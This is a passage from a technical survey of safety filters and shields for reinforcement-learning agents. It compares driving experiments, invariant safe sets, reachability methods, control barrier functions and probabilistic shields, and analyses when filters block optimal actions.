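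Suppose the agent drives at 30 metres per second, 36 metres behind a car travelling at 20. Its headway is 1.2 seconds, so the first cage requires braking of 0.4. The time to collision is 3.6 seconds, so the second cage requires none. If the agent proposes braking of 0.1, its car brakes at 0.4, but if it proposes 0.7, the car brakes at 0.7. Unlike the reversed steering, this correction grows with the danger and never weakens a stronger response from the agent.

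The agent collided 30 times in 5,000 training episodes without the cages and had no collisions when it trained with them. It also reached its best performance sooner with the cages, especially when it received a small penalty for triggering them. All versions ended up at the same level of reward.

In *Enforcing Hard State-Dependent Action Bounds on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, De Cooman, Suykens and Ortseifen worked on a harder task, driving on a three-lane highway with curves and other traffic. Their agent chose a target speed and a position across the road, and separate controllers carried out these choices. At each step, the filter calculated the highest speed from which the car could still avoid hitting the vehicle ahead and the range of positions it could safely move to.

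Their method never has to block a proposal. The agent always outputs a number ã between −1 and 1, and the simplest version stretches or shrinks that interval to fit the safe range from a_low to a_high:

$$a = a_{\text{low}} + \frac{a_{\text{high}} - a_{\text{low}}}{2}\,(\tilde{a} + 1)$$

If the safe speeds run from 0 to 20 metres per second, an output of 0 means 10 and an output of 1 means 20. The formula also works when the safe range and the full range have different centres, as with a rule such as "no right turns". In the lane-keeping example, where steering from 0 to 1 is allowed, an output of −0.2 becomes 0.4.

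Reversing the sign gives the agent two ways to do the same thing, since proposals of −0.2 and +0.2 both produce +0.2 in the danger region. Rescaling avoids this because a larger output always steers more to the left. However, the same output can have different effects in different states. In a lane-keeping version, an output of −0.2 would steer gently right at −0.49 and fairly hard left at −0.51.

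Over ten seeds, the filtered highway agents never crashed, even at the start of training. They converged after about 200,000 steps, compared with 800,000 for the unfiltered agents, which still crashed occasionally after extensive training. One limitation De Cooman and colleagues note is that the filter can use only one continuous range of actions in each state. If an obstacle is straight ahead, swerving left and swerving right may both be safe, but the filter has to rule out one of them.

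### Driving without the filter

Zoon's master's thesis, *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Shielding for Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), provides the best test of whether a driving agent relies on its shield. Zoon trained double DQN agents in CARLA, a driving simulator with detailed 3D scenes. In the main task, the car had to avoid hitting about ten other vehicles while driving along a straight road. It could accelerate and brake but not steer.

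Zoon built two shields. One predicts the next state for each action and executes the agent's highest-ranked action that passes a worst-case safety check. The other starts from a simple driving policy already known to be safe and allows only actions within a safe range based on that policy's choice. Agents trained with either shield had no collisions during training.

CARLA doesn't let the user set acceleration directly, so the shields relied on measurements of how the simulated car responds to its pedals. These measurements covered the car's acceleration for every pedal setting at speeds up to 27 metres per second.

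The agents also had a way to learn from blocked actions. In one version, Zoon added made-up experiences for those actions to the training data. In another, a change to the training objective taught the agent to avoid them. A third group of agents learned nothing from blocked actions. This isolates the effect of that learning, because all three groups used the same shield on the same task:

| Learning from blocked actions | Shield during the test | Collisions per km | Average speed (m/s) |
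|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up experiences | Off | 0.0 | 6.0 |
| Changed training objective | Off | 0.0 | 7.0 |
| None | Off | 1.1 | 5.2 |
| None | On | 0.0 | 6.5 |

Late in training, the shield still overruled about one in three actions by the agents that learned nothing from blocked actions. These agents drove well with the shield but badly without it. Their collision rates also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.8 per kilometre, which was larger than the average. Without data on dangerous actions, an agent's estimates for them are close to random, so some agents happen to be safe and others crash often.

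Politowicz and colleagues also store only executed actions, so their agent could come to rely on the filter, the same problem they criticise in the pre-computed shield.

Agents that learn from blocked actions can end up safer than unfiltered ones. Zoon's ordinary double DQN agents still had 0.2 collisions per kilometre after training, while agents trained with either shield and made-up experiences had none, even with the shield off. They were also faster, averaging 6.0 metres per second compared with the ordinary agents' 5.5. Agents trained with the shield based on a simple safe policy outperformed that policy, averaging 22.9 metres per second on an empty road compared with its 10.2.

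Kuutti and colleagues also tested their agents with the safety cages off, in 120 drives of up to five minutes each. For their full-sized networks, training with cages helped only slightly. Neither agent crashed, and the smallest headway was 1.69 seconds for the agent trained with cages and 1.53 seconds for the one trained without. However, the agent trained with cages came closer to the car in front in distance, at 13.4 metres compared with 15.3.

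Among deliberately small and poorly tuned networks, the one trained without cages crashed in all 120 drives, while the one trained with them never crashed, although its headway once fell to 0.79 seconds. The uncaged network had barely learned to drive, so this result shows that cages can help when training is otherwise failing. It doesn't show whether they make a competent driver safer.

### Do restrictions always speed up learning?

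Restricting a driving agent's actions often speeds up learning. Klose and Mester (2018), in *Simulated Autonomous Driving in a Realistic Driving Environment using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, limited a deep Q-network's actions according to the driving situation and found that it quickly learned to drive. More recent work shows that how a designer applies the restriction can matter as much as which actions it rules out.

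Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025), in *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving*, trained PPO agents in one of CARLA's towns. They aimed for faster learning and smoother driving, not a safety guarantee. The full action set had 11 steering values from −0.5 to 0.5, each with or without acceleration. One restricted agent could use only five fixed values between −0.2 and 0.2. Another had a mask that hid any steering value more than 0.2 from the current one. A third chose how much to change the current steering, by at most 0.2.

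The table shows how many steps each agent needed to reach 60 percent of the highest average reward in the experiment, and how often it completed its test routes:

| Steering choices | Training steps to target | Straight routes | One-turn routes | Full training route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 values | 1.88 million | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Five fixed values | 1.41 million | 75% | 50% | 100% |
| Mask around current steering | 2.75 million | 100% | 25% | 100% |
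| Change to current steering | 1.02 million | 100% | 70% | 80% |

The last two agents could make almost the same movements, since both could change the steering by up to 0.2 per step. Yet the masked agent learned more slowly than the unrestricted agent, while the other learned almost twice as fast as the unrestricted agent. This is probably because of how they represented their choices. The masked agent had to learn about 22 actions, most of which were hidden at any moment. The other agent had only 10, and an action such as "a little more to the left" meant the same thing everywhere.

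The success rates are less reliable. Delavari and colleagues tested the agent on four straight routes and four one-turn routes, five times each. The agent always took its most probable action, so the five drives on each route were probably similar. A score of 25 percent may mean only that the agent could handle one route out of four.

A mask for smooth driving could also make a car less safe. An agent that can change its steering by only 0.2 per step needs three steps to go from straight ahead to 0.5, even if a child runs into the road. This is another reason to keep efficiency rules separate from safety rules, so that the safety rules can override them in an emergency.

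### What the simulators leave out

Talpaert, Sobh and colleagues observed that most deep reinforcement learning research on driving used toy examples in simulators such as TORCS and CARLA. The experiments above largely fit that description. The lane-keeping car and the racing car drove with no other traffic. Kuutti and colleagues simulated one other vehicle on a straight lane, though they varied how slippery the road was. Zoon included more traffic but left out steering.

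The highway simulation by De Cooman and colleagues was the most complete of the safety tests, but it was easier for the filter in other ways. The surrounding cars followed fixed rules. The filter's calculations were based on every car braking equally hard and a following car reacting instantly. A delayed reaction or a worn brake would make some of the speeds it allowed unsafe.

Some researchers have used recordings of real traffic. Delavari and colleagues describe a lane-changing filter by Krasowski, Wang and Althoff that predicts every position nearby vehicles could reach and blocks lane changes that might conflict with those positions. If no safe lane change remains, an automatic cruise control takes over. The filter prevented all collisions on German highway data. Recorded drivers behave more realistically than scripted ones, but they can't react to what the agent does.

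Simulators also give filters better information than a real car would have. Suppose a car's camera misjudges its position on the 10-metre-wide road by half a metre. A car at −0.55 appears to be at −0.45, so the lane-keeping rule doesn't apply. The designer could start the danger region closer to the centre to allow for such errors, but the filter would then block correct steering on more bends.

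## Can a rule that looks at one action keep the agent out of danger?

A rule that labels one action at a time can keep an agent safe indefinitely, but only if each label accounts for what the agent will still be able to do afterwards. Hand-written rules often leave this out. They can then allow every action on the way to a crash, because no single action looks bad until the crash is unavoidable.

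### The braking car

Suppose a car is heading for a wall at 20 metres per second, and its brakes can slow it by at most 5 metres per second every second. With speed v and braking strength b, its stopping distance is

$$\frac{v^2}{2b} = \frac{20^2}{2 \times 5} = 40 \text{ metres}$$

Suppose a designer forbids the agent from accelerating within 10 metres of the wall. The agent holds its speed of 20 metres per second until it gets that close, then brakes as hard as it can, at 5 metres per second squared. It still hits the wall at √(20² − 2 × 5 × 10), or about 17 metres per second, without ever taking a forbidden action. The crash became unavoidable 30 metres before the rule first applied.

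Extending the danger region to 40 metres and requiring full braking inside it would fix the problem only at this speed. At 30 metres per second the car needs 90 metres to stop, so it would still hit the wall at about 22 metres per second. At 5 metres per second it needs only 2.5 metres, so the rule would make it brake far too early.

Politowicz and colleagues write that shields "can only guarantee safety for a single step", and give the example of a vehicle that turns too late to overcome its momentum. This limit depends on which states the user counts as safe, though they attribute it to shields in general. They define an action as safe if the next state belongs to a set of safe states that the user chooses. The guarantee lasts only one step if that set includes every state except a crash, but it can last forever if the set is chosen better.

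### Invariant safe sets

*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes states that satisfy the safety constraints now from states in which a given policy will keep satisfying them. A car 10 metres from the wall and heading for it at 20 metres per second satisfies the constraints now, but no policy can stop it from violating them later.

An *invariant safe set* is a set of safe states in which some action always keeps the system inside the set. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) gives a definition that amounts to two conditions on every state s in the set C:

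- s is not a failure, and
- some action a leads to a next state τ(s,a) that is also in C.

The second condition accounts for later steps. Because it keeps the next state in C, that state also has a suitable action, and so does the state after that.

For the car, the right set contains every combination of distance d and speed v that leaves enough room to stop. It is convenient to define a margin

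$$m = 2bd - v^2$$

which is zero when the distance exactly equals the stopping distance. If the car accelerates at a for Δ seconds (with a negative for braking), the margin becomes

$$m' = m - (a + b)(2v + a\Delta)\Delta$$

Under full braking, a = −b and the margin doesn't change. A car with a margin of zero or more can therefore brake to a stop without the margin becoming negative, so the states with m ≥ 0 form an invariant safe set. This is the largest such set, because a car with a negative margin will crash even under full braking.

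The correct filter allows an action only if m′ is at least zero. At 20 metres per second, with a decision every 0.1 seconds, it gives these limits:

| Action | Shortest distance at which the filter allows it |
|---|---|
| Accelerate at 3 m/s² | 43.2 m |
| Hold speed | 42.0 m |
| Brake fully | 40.0 m |

If the car starts with enough room to stop, this filter prevents it from ever hitting the wall. The filter is also a Type 2 permissibility function, since its only inputs are the current state and the proposed action. The flaw in the 10-metre rule was therefore that its designer chose the labels without working out the stopping distance, not that the rule labelled single actions.

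Smaller invariant sets are also safe, but a filter based on one blocks safe actions unnecessarily. For example, the states in which the car is stationary form an invariant set, but a filter that kept the car in that set would forbid driving. Oh and colleagues therefore define their ideal filter by the largest invariant set.

For the braking car, finding that set takes a few lines of algebra. Most systems are too complicated for this, so researchers have developed several ways to compute the set or to do without it.

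### Solving a game before training

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate their method with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Each second, between 0 and 1 litre flows out and, when the inlet valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each switch.

The designer writes these requirements in *linear temporal logic*, a notation for statements about sequences of events. G means "always" and X means "at the next step", so part of the specification reads

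$$G(\text{level} < 100) \;\land\; G\big((\text{closed} \land X\,\text{open}) \rightarrow XX\,\text{open} \land XXX\,\text{open}\big)$$

The second half states that if the valve is closed now and open at the next step, it must also be open for the two steps after that. The shield is then constructed as follows:

1. Software turns the specification into an automaton, a simple machine that keeps track of how long the valve has been in its current position.
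2. The designer supplies a second automaton that describes which water levels can follow which.
3. The software combines the two into a game with 602 states. In each round, the environment picks a water level that the second automaton allows, and the controller then picks a valve position.
4. An algorithm removes every state that breaks the specification. It then removes every state from which the environment can force the game into a removed state, and repeats this until nothing changes. The remaining states are the *winning region*, which is an invariant safe set.
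5. The shield allows an action only if it leads to a state in the winning region.

The resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, a limit nobody had to work out by hand. In three seconds, up to 6 litres can flow in while nothing flows out, which could take the tank from 93 to 99. A rule that checked only the next second would allow the valve to open at 97, and the tank could then reach 103 before the valve was allowed to close.

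This foresight depends on the second automaton. The shield only has to work in environments that match that model, so if the real tank does something the automaton rules out, that counts as a win for the controller in the game. For example, if the inlet could deliver 3 litres per second, the shield would still allow the controller to open the valve at 93, even though the level could then reach 102.

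The other limit is the number of states. With distance in half-metre steps up to 200 metres and speed in half-metre-per-second steps up to 40, the braking car has about 32,000 states. Adding a second car with its own distance and speed raises this to about a billion. Designers can reduce the number by leaving out anything irrelevant to safety, but Krasowski and colleagues still consider the approach suitable only for small, discrete state spaces.

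### Simulating a fallback

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* uses a shield that checks only the agent's current situation, which avoids computing the whole set in advance. The shield simulates the proposed action for one step and then simulates a backup policy, which for a car could be to slam on the brakes. If the backup policy avoids failure and reaches a state known to be safe indefinitely, such as standing still, the shield accepts the action. Otherwise, it executes the backup policy immediately.

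Suppose the car is 43 metres from the wall at 20 metres per second. If the agent proposes accelerating at 3 metres per second squared, the car will be about 41.0 metres away after 0.1 seconds and will need 41.2 metres to stop. The simulation ends in a crash, so the shield brakes. If the agent proposes holding its speed, the simulated car stops a metre short of the wall, so the shield accepts. The formula gives the same decisions, but the designer didn't need to derive it.

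The shield accepts an action only after checking that the backup policy would work from the resulting state, so the backup is always available when needed, provided that the agent starts in a state from which it works.

A crash-free simulation is enough only if it ends in a state that is safe indefinitely. An agent braking fully from 20 metres per second travels 17.5 metres in the first second. A shield that simulated only one second and accepted any action with a crash-free continuation would accept every action until the wall was about 17.5 metres away. Even with full braking from there, the agent would hit the wall at 15 metres per second. If the shield requires a safe end state, a simulation that is too short makes it reject good actions instead of accepting bad ones.

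*Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (2021) tested a shield that looked five steps ahead, without a fixed backup policy. With it, two trained agents fully satisfied the safety properties that needed little foresight, without retraining. However, the computation grows exponentially with the number of steps. With four available actions, there are 1,024 sequences of five actions but more than a million of ten. One property in the game *Bowling* would have required looking hundreds of frames ahead. Simulating a single backup policy takes much less computation, because doubling the number of steps only doubles the work.

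*Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) extends the look-ahead with a shield that simulates a limited number of steps in a learned model of the game and uses neural networks to estimate the danger after that. This avoids long simulations, but the part of the check beyond the simulated steps is an estimate.

Simulating a fallback works well in unfamiliar surroundings. A car can add the obstacles its sensors detect to the simulation, whereas a shield computed in advance has to cover every possible arrangement of obstacles. The designer needs an accurate simulator and a good backup policy. A good backup policy is easy to design for a car, but a pole balanced upright falls at the slightest disturbance, so its backup policy has to keep correcting it. With a poor backup policy, the shield rejects more actions but remains safe.

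### Reachability analysis and control barrier functions

*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis* works backwards from the failure states to find the states from which no control can prevent failure. The remaining states form the largest invariant safe set. The calculation can also assume the worst disturbance within given limits, such as the strongest expected gust of wind.

The usual method computes a value at every point of a grid over the state space. With 100 points per variable, cart-pole's four variables need 100 million grid points, and the six variables of a drone that flies in a vertical plane need a trillion. Krasowski and colleagues call the method infeasible beyond four variables. Once the values are computed, using them during training takes little computation.

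*Set-based reachability analysis* works forwards from the current state to compute a set guaranteed to contain every state the system could reach after the proposed action. It then checks that the whole set is safe. The computation required typically grows only polynomially with the number of variables, but the method can't represent safe regions of every shape.

A *control barrier function* h is positive inside a safe region and zero at its edge. Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions*, use a filter that requires

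$$h(s_{t+1}) \ge (1 - \eta)\,h(s_t)$$

where η is between 0 and 1. The system can therefore lose at most a fraction η of its remaining margin at each step.

The braking car's margin m can serve as h. With η = 0.1 and a speed of 20 metres per second, the filter has these effects:

| Distance to wall | Margin now | Smallest margin allowed next | What the car must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 200 | 180 | It may hold its speed |
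| 50 m | 100 | 90 | Brake at about 2.5 m/s² or more |
| 40 m | 0 | 0 | Brake fully |

The car starts braking gently well before it has to, whereas the earlier filter allowed it to hold its speed until 42 metres and then required almost full braking.

At each step, Cheng and colleagues' filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the smallest correction that satisfies the condition. They start with a rough model of the system and learn its errors from data using a *Gaussian process*, a statistical method that estimates the uncertainty in its predictions. The filter allows for the remaining uncertainty, so the guarantee holds only with high probability. Fitting a Gaussian process takes time proportional to the cube of the number of data points, so they use only about the latest 1,000.

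The difficult part is finding h. For the car, it came from the stopping distance, but a complicated machine may have no obvious candidate, and moving obstacles make the search harder. According to *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, the functions designers find generally cover only part of the largest safe set.

The methods compare as follows:

| Method | What the designer must know | Work before training | Work at each step |
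|---|---|---|---|
| Safety game | A formal requirement and a finite model | Grows exponentially with the number of variables | Very little |
| Simulated fallback | A simulator, a backup policy and states known to be safe indefinitely | Little, unless the backup policy has to be trained | Grows in proportion to the number of simulated steps |
| Hamilton-Jacobi reachability | Equations of motion and limits on disturbances | Grows exponentially with the number of variables | Very little |
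| Set-based reachability | Equations of motion, limits on disturbances and a safe end set or fallback | Finding the end set or fallback | Usually grows polynomially with the number of variables |
| Control barrier function | A model, which may be rough if its errors are bounded, and the function h | Finding h, which can be very hard | One optimisation problem, often small |

### Do hand-written rules avoid the need for a model?

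Politowicz and colleagues argue that labelling actions avoids the need for an accurate model. A shield based on safe states needs such a model to predict where an action will lead before the agent takes it, while a list of unsafe actions only requires looking up the current state and action. They also find it more natural to call actions unsafe and states merely dangerous.

Like any hand-written Type 2 rule, their filter relies on the designer's predictions about the dynamics, though it computes none itself. The cart-pole rule is correct only if pushing towards the tilt slows the fall and 3 degrees leaves enough time to recover. The Flappy Bird rule is correct only if a bird that waits until it is below the gap to start flapping can still climb back in time.

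People can test an explicit model. Suppose the braking car's filter assumes b = 5. If b is only 4 on a wet road, the car needs 50 metres to stop instead of 40, and the filter could let it hit the wall at about 9 metres per second. An engineer could find this error before any crash by braking on an empty wet road and measuring how far the car travels. The rule "don't accelerate within 10 metres" also depends on an assumption about the brakes, but it doesn't predict a stopping distance to compare with the measurement, so an error could go unnoticed until the car hits the wall.

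Hand-written rules have an advantage when rough knowledge is enough. A designer who knows only that the car never exceeds 20 metres per second and that full braking always slows it by at least 4 metres per second squared can require full braking within 55 metres of the wall. This rule blocks some safe actions at low speeds, but it is safe and needs no simulation. It still relies on a model, namely the two limits and the stopping-distance formula. The designer therefore has to understand the dynamics but does not need to build a detailed model of them.

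The argument about dangerous states also has some merit. Politowicz and colleagues point out that their filter still forbids unsafe actions after the agent has entered an unsafe state. For a car 10 metres from the wall at 20 metres per second, every action leads to a crash, so a filter that accepts only safe actions would reject them all. A rule that requires braking at least lowers the speed of the impact. But state-based shields can do this too, by choosing the least dangerous action when none is safe.

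A designer can also use a model to check a hand-written rule instead of replacing it. All three 2024 tasks ran in simulators, so the dynamics were available. The designer could start the simulator at many points along the edge of the danger region, with the backup policy in control, and see from which points the agent could still recover. For the 10-metre rule, a single run at 20 metres per second would reveal the problem.

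### When outcomes depend on chance

The 2024 method assumes that an action in a given state always has the same result. Without this assumption, the strictest approach, used by Oh and colleagues, is to allow an action only if every possible next state is in the invariant safe set. If the car's brakes might deliver anything between 4 and 5, the filter has to use 4.

This fails when there is no worst case to plan for. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) adds a random disturbance to every step and notes that guaranteeing safety is then generally impossible, so a designer can only limit the probability of failure.

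The shielding toolkit that Pranger and Könighofer released in June 2026 does this by calculating a risk for each action in each state:

$$\text{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\; p_{\min}(s')$$

Here P(s′|s,a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′, and p_min(s′) is the lowest probability of failure that any policy can achieve from s′. The shield allows actions whose risk is at or below a threshold the designer chooses. If no action qualifies, it allows only the least risky ones.

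Suppose the car is 45 metres from the wall at 20 metres per second, and there is a 5 percent chance that the road is icy, which would reduce b to 4. The car needs 40 metres to stop on a dry road and 50 on an icy one, so even immediate full braking has a 0.05 risk of hitting the wall. With a threshold of 0.01, no action is permissible, and the shield falls back on full braking. A shield with this threshold should have kept the car from getting so close.

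The threshold limits the risk of one action followed by the safest possible behaviour, but the agent may follow it with another risky action instead. If the agent walks along a cliff edge and each step carries a 1 percent risk of falling, every step meets a threshold of 0.01, but the chance that it falls within 100 steps is about 63 percent. A rule that checks each action separately can therefore still let the agent into danger, unless the threshold is zero or the designer also limits the total risk.

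In one of Pranger and Könighofer's tests, an agent had to cross slippery tiles next to lava. With shield thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, the agent fell in a few times during training. Without a shield, it learned the task reasonably well but kept falling in throughout training. In another test, an opponent patrolled the grid. The shield was designed for an opponent that makes the worst possible moves and used a threshold of zero, and the agent learned to avoid the opponent consistently.

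The toolkit can also limit how far ahead the shield looks. Pranger and Könighofer's sample code calculates the chance of failure within 15 steps. With steps of 0.1 seconds, the braking car takes 40 steps to stop, so a 15-step limit would be too short.

Outside the toolkit's own grid worlds, the designer has to write the model and a function that translates the agent's observations into the model's states. The toolkit stores every state individually, so it can handle only small models.

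### When the agent can't observe everything

A filter may also have to work without access to the agent's exact state. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) handles this by tracking the *belief support*, the set of all states the agent could be in given its past actions and observations. After each action, the shield works out every state that could follow from any state in the set, then drops those that don't match the new observation. It allows an action only if the action is safe from every state in the set and leaves the agent able to stay safe afterwards.

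If fog makes it impossible to tell whether the wall is 41 or 50 metres away, the car at 20 metres per second has to brake as if it were 41, however likely each distance is. The designer therefore needs to know which transitions are possible but not their probabilities. The shield can still fail if the real system makes a transition that is missing from the model.

The number of possible belief supports grows very quickly with the number of states. Ten states can form 1,023 sets, and 65 states can form about 37 billion billion. Carr and colleagues reduce the problem by dividing the environment into overlapping parts and computing a separate shield for each. The agent can take only actions that all the relevant shields allow.

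They measured the time needed to compute shields for a maze with hidden traps, in which the agent doesn't know where it started and sometimes moves two squares instead of one:

| Maze | States | One shield | Divided shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 65 | 18 s | 5 s |
| 10 × 10 | 101 | 598 s | 55 s |
| 16 × 16 | 257 | 6,314 s | 1,504 s |
| 20 × 20 | 401 | Timed out | 1,605 s |

Dividing the maze makes larger problems feasible, but 27 minutes for 401 states is still a long time. Even the simple car model above had 32,000 states, though a car usually has much better information about its position than the agent in the maze.

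A designer could apply a hand-written rule in the same way, by forbidding any action that the rule forbids in at least one of the possible states. This takes almost no computation, but it can leave the agent with no permitted action. If a cart-pole agent can't tell which way the pole is leaning, the rule forbids a left push in one possible state and a right push in the other, so the agent can't push either way. A shield computed from belief supports is meant to prevent that situation by restricting actions several steps earlier, for example to keep the pole close enough to vertical that either push is still safe.

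## What can a filter cut off from the search?

To keep an agent safe several steps ahead, a filter has to forbid some actions well before any harm would occur. If it forbids too many, the agent may never find the best safe way to do its task. How much this hurts the agent's performance depends more on which actions the filter still allows than on how many it blocks.

### When blocking costs nothing

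If the warehouse robot's dock is three squares up and three to the right across an open floor, a rule that forbids going up from the starting square does no harm, because going right first is just as short. If shelves make the upward route the only short one, the same rule forces a detour and lowers the return. If the only door to the dock is above the starting square, the rule makes everything behind the door unreachable, and the robot cannot learn what is there.

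"Optimal" here means the highest return the robot can earn while meeting the safety requirement. Banning it from passing between two workers also lowers the return, but this doesn't count as over-blocking because the safety requirement rules out that move.

Let V\*(s) be the best safe return from state s, Q\*(s,a) the best safe return after taking action a there, and A_φ(s) the set of permitted actions. The filter costs nothing in any state the agent can reach if and only if each of those states keeps at least one optimal action:

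$$\max_{a \in A_\varphi(s)} Q^*(s,a) = V^*(s)$$

An agent that always takes such an action earns V\* from wherever it is. If the designer cares only about the return from the starting state, keeping one optimal route open from start to finish is enough. For example, if a river has two equally short bridges, a rule can close either one without lowering the return, but closing both would leave no optimal route. A designer therefore can't confirm that a list of forbidden actions preserves the optimal return by checking each action separately.

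Often the best permitted action is only nearly optimal. Suppose that in every reachable state it is within e of the best, and let L be the largest loss in return over those states. Taking the permitted action costs at most e now and at most L from the next state onwards, discounted by γ. So

$$L \le e + \gamma L, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad L \le \frac{e}{1-\gamma}$$

With e = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the loss can be as high as 10. For example, if a robot earns 1 per step at full speed but 0.9 at the speed the filter allows, its return falls from 100 to 90. If it gave up 0.1 just once, it would lose only that 0.1.

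The bound describes the best policy the filter permits, which the agent still has to find. *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes* (2014) sets a stricter standard for software that offers a human user several actions. It requires even the worst sequence of permitted choices to be nearly optimal, since the user might pick any of them. A learning agent can find out which permitted actions are bad, so a filter may leave those in.

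### A rule that closes a safe bridge

In the grid below, a robot starts at S and has to reach G. The squares marked ~ are water, which destroys the robot, and = is a bridge. The robot moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right, and every move succeeds. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching G and 0 otherwise, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9.

```
.  .  .  .  .
.  .  .  .  .
.  .  ~  .  .
.  .  ~  .  .
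S  .  =  .  G
.  .  ~  .  .
```

The bridge is safe for a robot that drives straight across. But suppose the designer, wanting a margin for error, forbids stepping onto any square that shares an edge with water. The bridge has water on both sides, so the rule closes it. It also closes the square just above the river, which leaves only the top row as a way across.

| Rule | Shortest permitted route | Return from S |
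|---|---|---|
| Never step into water | 4 steps | 0.9³ = 0.729 |
| Never step beside water | 12 steps | 0.9¹¹ = 0.314 |
| Never step beside water, river one square longer at the top | None | 0 |

The detour reduces the robot's return by 57 percent and is much harder to find by chance. If the robot picks each of the four moves with equal probability and stands still when the filter blocks one, it has a 1 in 256 chance of crossing an open bridge in its first four moves. Its chance of completing one of the four shortest detours in its first twelve moves is about 1 in 4 million.

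In the last row of the table, the robot could still drive around the river, but the rule forbids the one square it would have to use. Every episode returns 0, so the robot has no basis for preferring one action to another. More exploration noise doesn't help, because the filter checks noisy actions too. The robot also can't discover why it is failing, because a missing reward or a goal too far away to find by chance would produce the same data.

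The bound is little help in predicting this. On the square just before the bridge, crossing is worth 0.81, and the best permitted move, going back to S, has a Q\* of 0.656. The gap of 0.154 is the largest anywhere the robot can go, so the bound is 0.154/0.1 = 1.54, which is more than the goal is worth. The gap is also the same whether or not the detour is open, because Q\* is calculated as if the robot could turn round and cross the bridge on its next try, which the rule never allows.

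A risk threshold can close a bridge in the same way. If crossing a slippery bridge carries a 2 percent risk, a threshold of 5 percent leaves it open and a threshold of 1 percent closes it. In the lava worlds of Pranger and Könighofer, the threshold also determines how far from the lava the agent has to stay.

### The theorem on perfect filters

Many researchers have assumed that filtering inevitably limits how well an agent can perform. In October 2025, Oh and colleagues proved that it need not. Their theorem concerns a *perfect filter*, built on the largest invariant safe set. If the agent proposes action a in state s, the filter executes F(s,a), and in every state of the set two conditions hold:

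- the executed action always keeps the agent in the set, and
- if the proposed action would do so, the filter leaves it unchanged.

The theorem also assumes that every episode starts inside the set, that rewards are bounded, and that neither the environment nor the filter changes over time. Under these assumptions, the agent never fails during training. An algorithm that converges in ordinary environments of this type also converges with the filter on, if its usual requirements, such as enough exploration, still hold. The resulting policy, run with the same filter, earns as much reward as the best policy that never fails.

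The proof compares two Bellman equations. The first is for an agent that can propose anything and has a filter, and the second is for an agent that chooses only among safe actions:

$$V_{\text{filtered}}(s) = \max_{a \in A}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(s,F(s,a)) + \gamma V_{\text{filtered}}(s')\,\big]$$

$$V_{\text{safe}}(s) = \max_{a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)} \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(s,a) + \gamma V_{\text{safe}}(s')\,\big]$$

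The filter leaves each safe action unchanged and replaces each unsafe one with a safe action, so as a ranges over all actions, F(s,a) ranges over exactly the safe ones. The two maxima are therefore equal. In front of the stairwell, for instance, proposing to drive straight has the same value as the left turn that the filter substitutes, so it doesn't change the maximum. The two equations are thus the same, and with γ below 1 they have only one solution.

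The same reasoning applies to a stricter filter, where F(s,a) permits only some of the safe actions. The agent converges on the best policy that uses only those actions. If they include an optimal action in every state, that policy is still optimal, even though the filter blocks some safe actions.

The theorem describes the limit of training, not how long training takes. Convergence has been proved for cases such as Q-learning with a table of values, but deep networks generally have no such guarantee. The comparison also covers only policies with exactly zero chance of failure. A perfect filter would block the agent from crossing the bridge if it had even a one-in-a-million chance of collapsing.

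### Testing the theorem

Oh and colleagues could only approximate a perfect filter in their Safety Gymnasium experiments. They put the limit for exact computation at about six continuous variables, but their simulated car's observations contained 72 numbers in the goal-reaching task and 40 in the circling task. So they used reinforcement learning to train a fallback policy for 2 million steps. Their stricter filter simulated up to 100 steps of this fallback and accepted an action only if the car safely came almost to a standstill.

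The agent then trained for 100,000 steps on the goal task and 150,000 on the circling task. On the goal task, agents with either filter finished with about the same return as the unfiltered agent. Constrained Policy Optimization, the other comparison method, reached that level only with much longer training. On the circling task, the agent with the stricter filter earned clearly more than the others.

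These results fit the theorem but test it only weakly. The theorem guarantees the return of the best safe policy, but that return is unknown in both tasks. Filtering cannot raise the best possible return, because an unfiltered agent could have driven the same way as the filtered one. The unfiltered agent's lower return in the circling task therefore shows that it had not finished learning. In the goal task, the shortest path often misses the pillars, so even an overly strict filter might have blocked few useful actions.

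The count of zero violations also leaves out the training of the fallback policy, which took 20 times as many steps as the goal task and presumably involved many simulated crashes. This is no problem if a good simulator exists, but the method moves the dangerous learning into the fallback policy's training rather than avoiding it.

### Why a hand-written rule may not qualify

The rules that Politowicz and colleagues wrote meet neither condition for a perfect filter. Reversing the steering doesn't always keep the car on the road, which violates the first condition. The rules violate the second by blocking some actions that would keep the agent in the safe set, such as correct steering on a bend, or a bad push in cart-pole that the next push can correct.

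A hand-written rule can still be harmless if it forbids only actions that could never be optimal, because every state then keeps all its optimal actions. But only the designer's judgement supports the claim that those actions are never optimal. The designer of the river rule would have said that stepping beside water is dangerous and can't be part of a good route, and would have been wrong about the bridge.

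A designer can partly check a filter using Assumption 1, that an unsafe action earns the lowest reward and ends the episode, by trying each type of blocked action in a simulator. If the episode continues, as it does when the robot steps onto the bridge, the assumption doesn't show that the action is sub-optimal. Blocking the action may still be justified, but the designer needs another reason for it.

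### Spending a risk allowance

Shields can block fewer actions if the designer accepts a small total probability of failure. However, Heck, Macák and colleagues proved in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (May 2026) that such shields cannot entirely avoid over-blocking.

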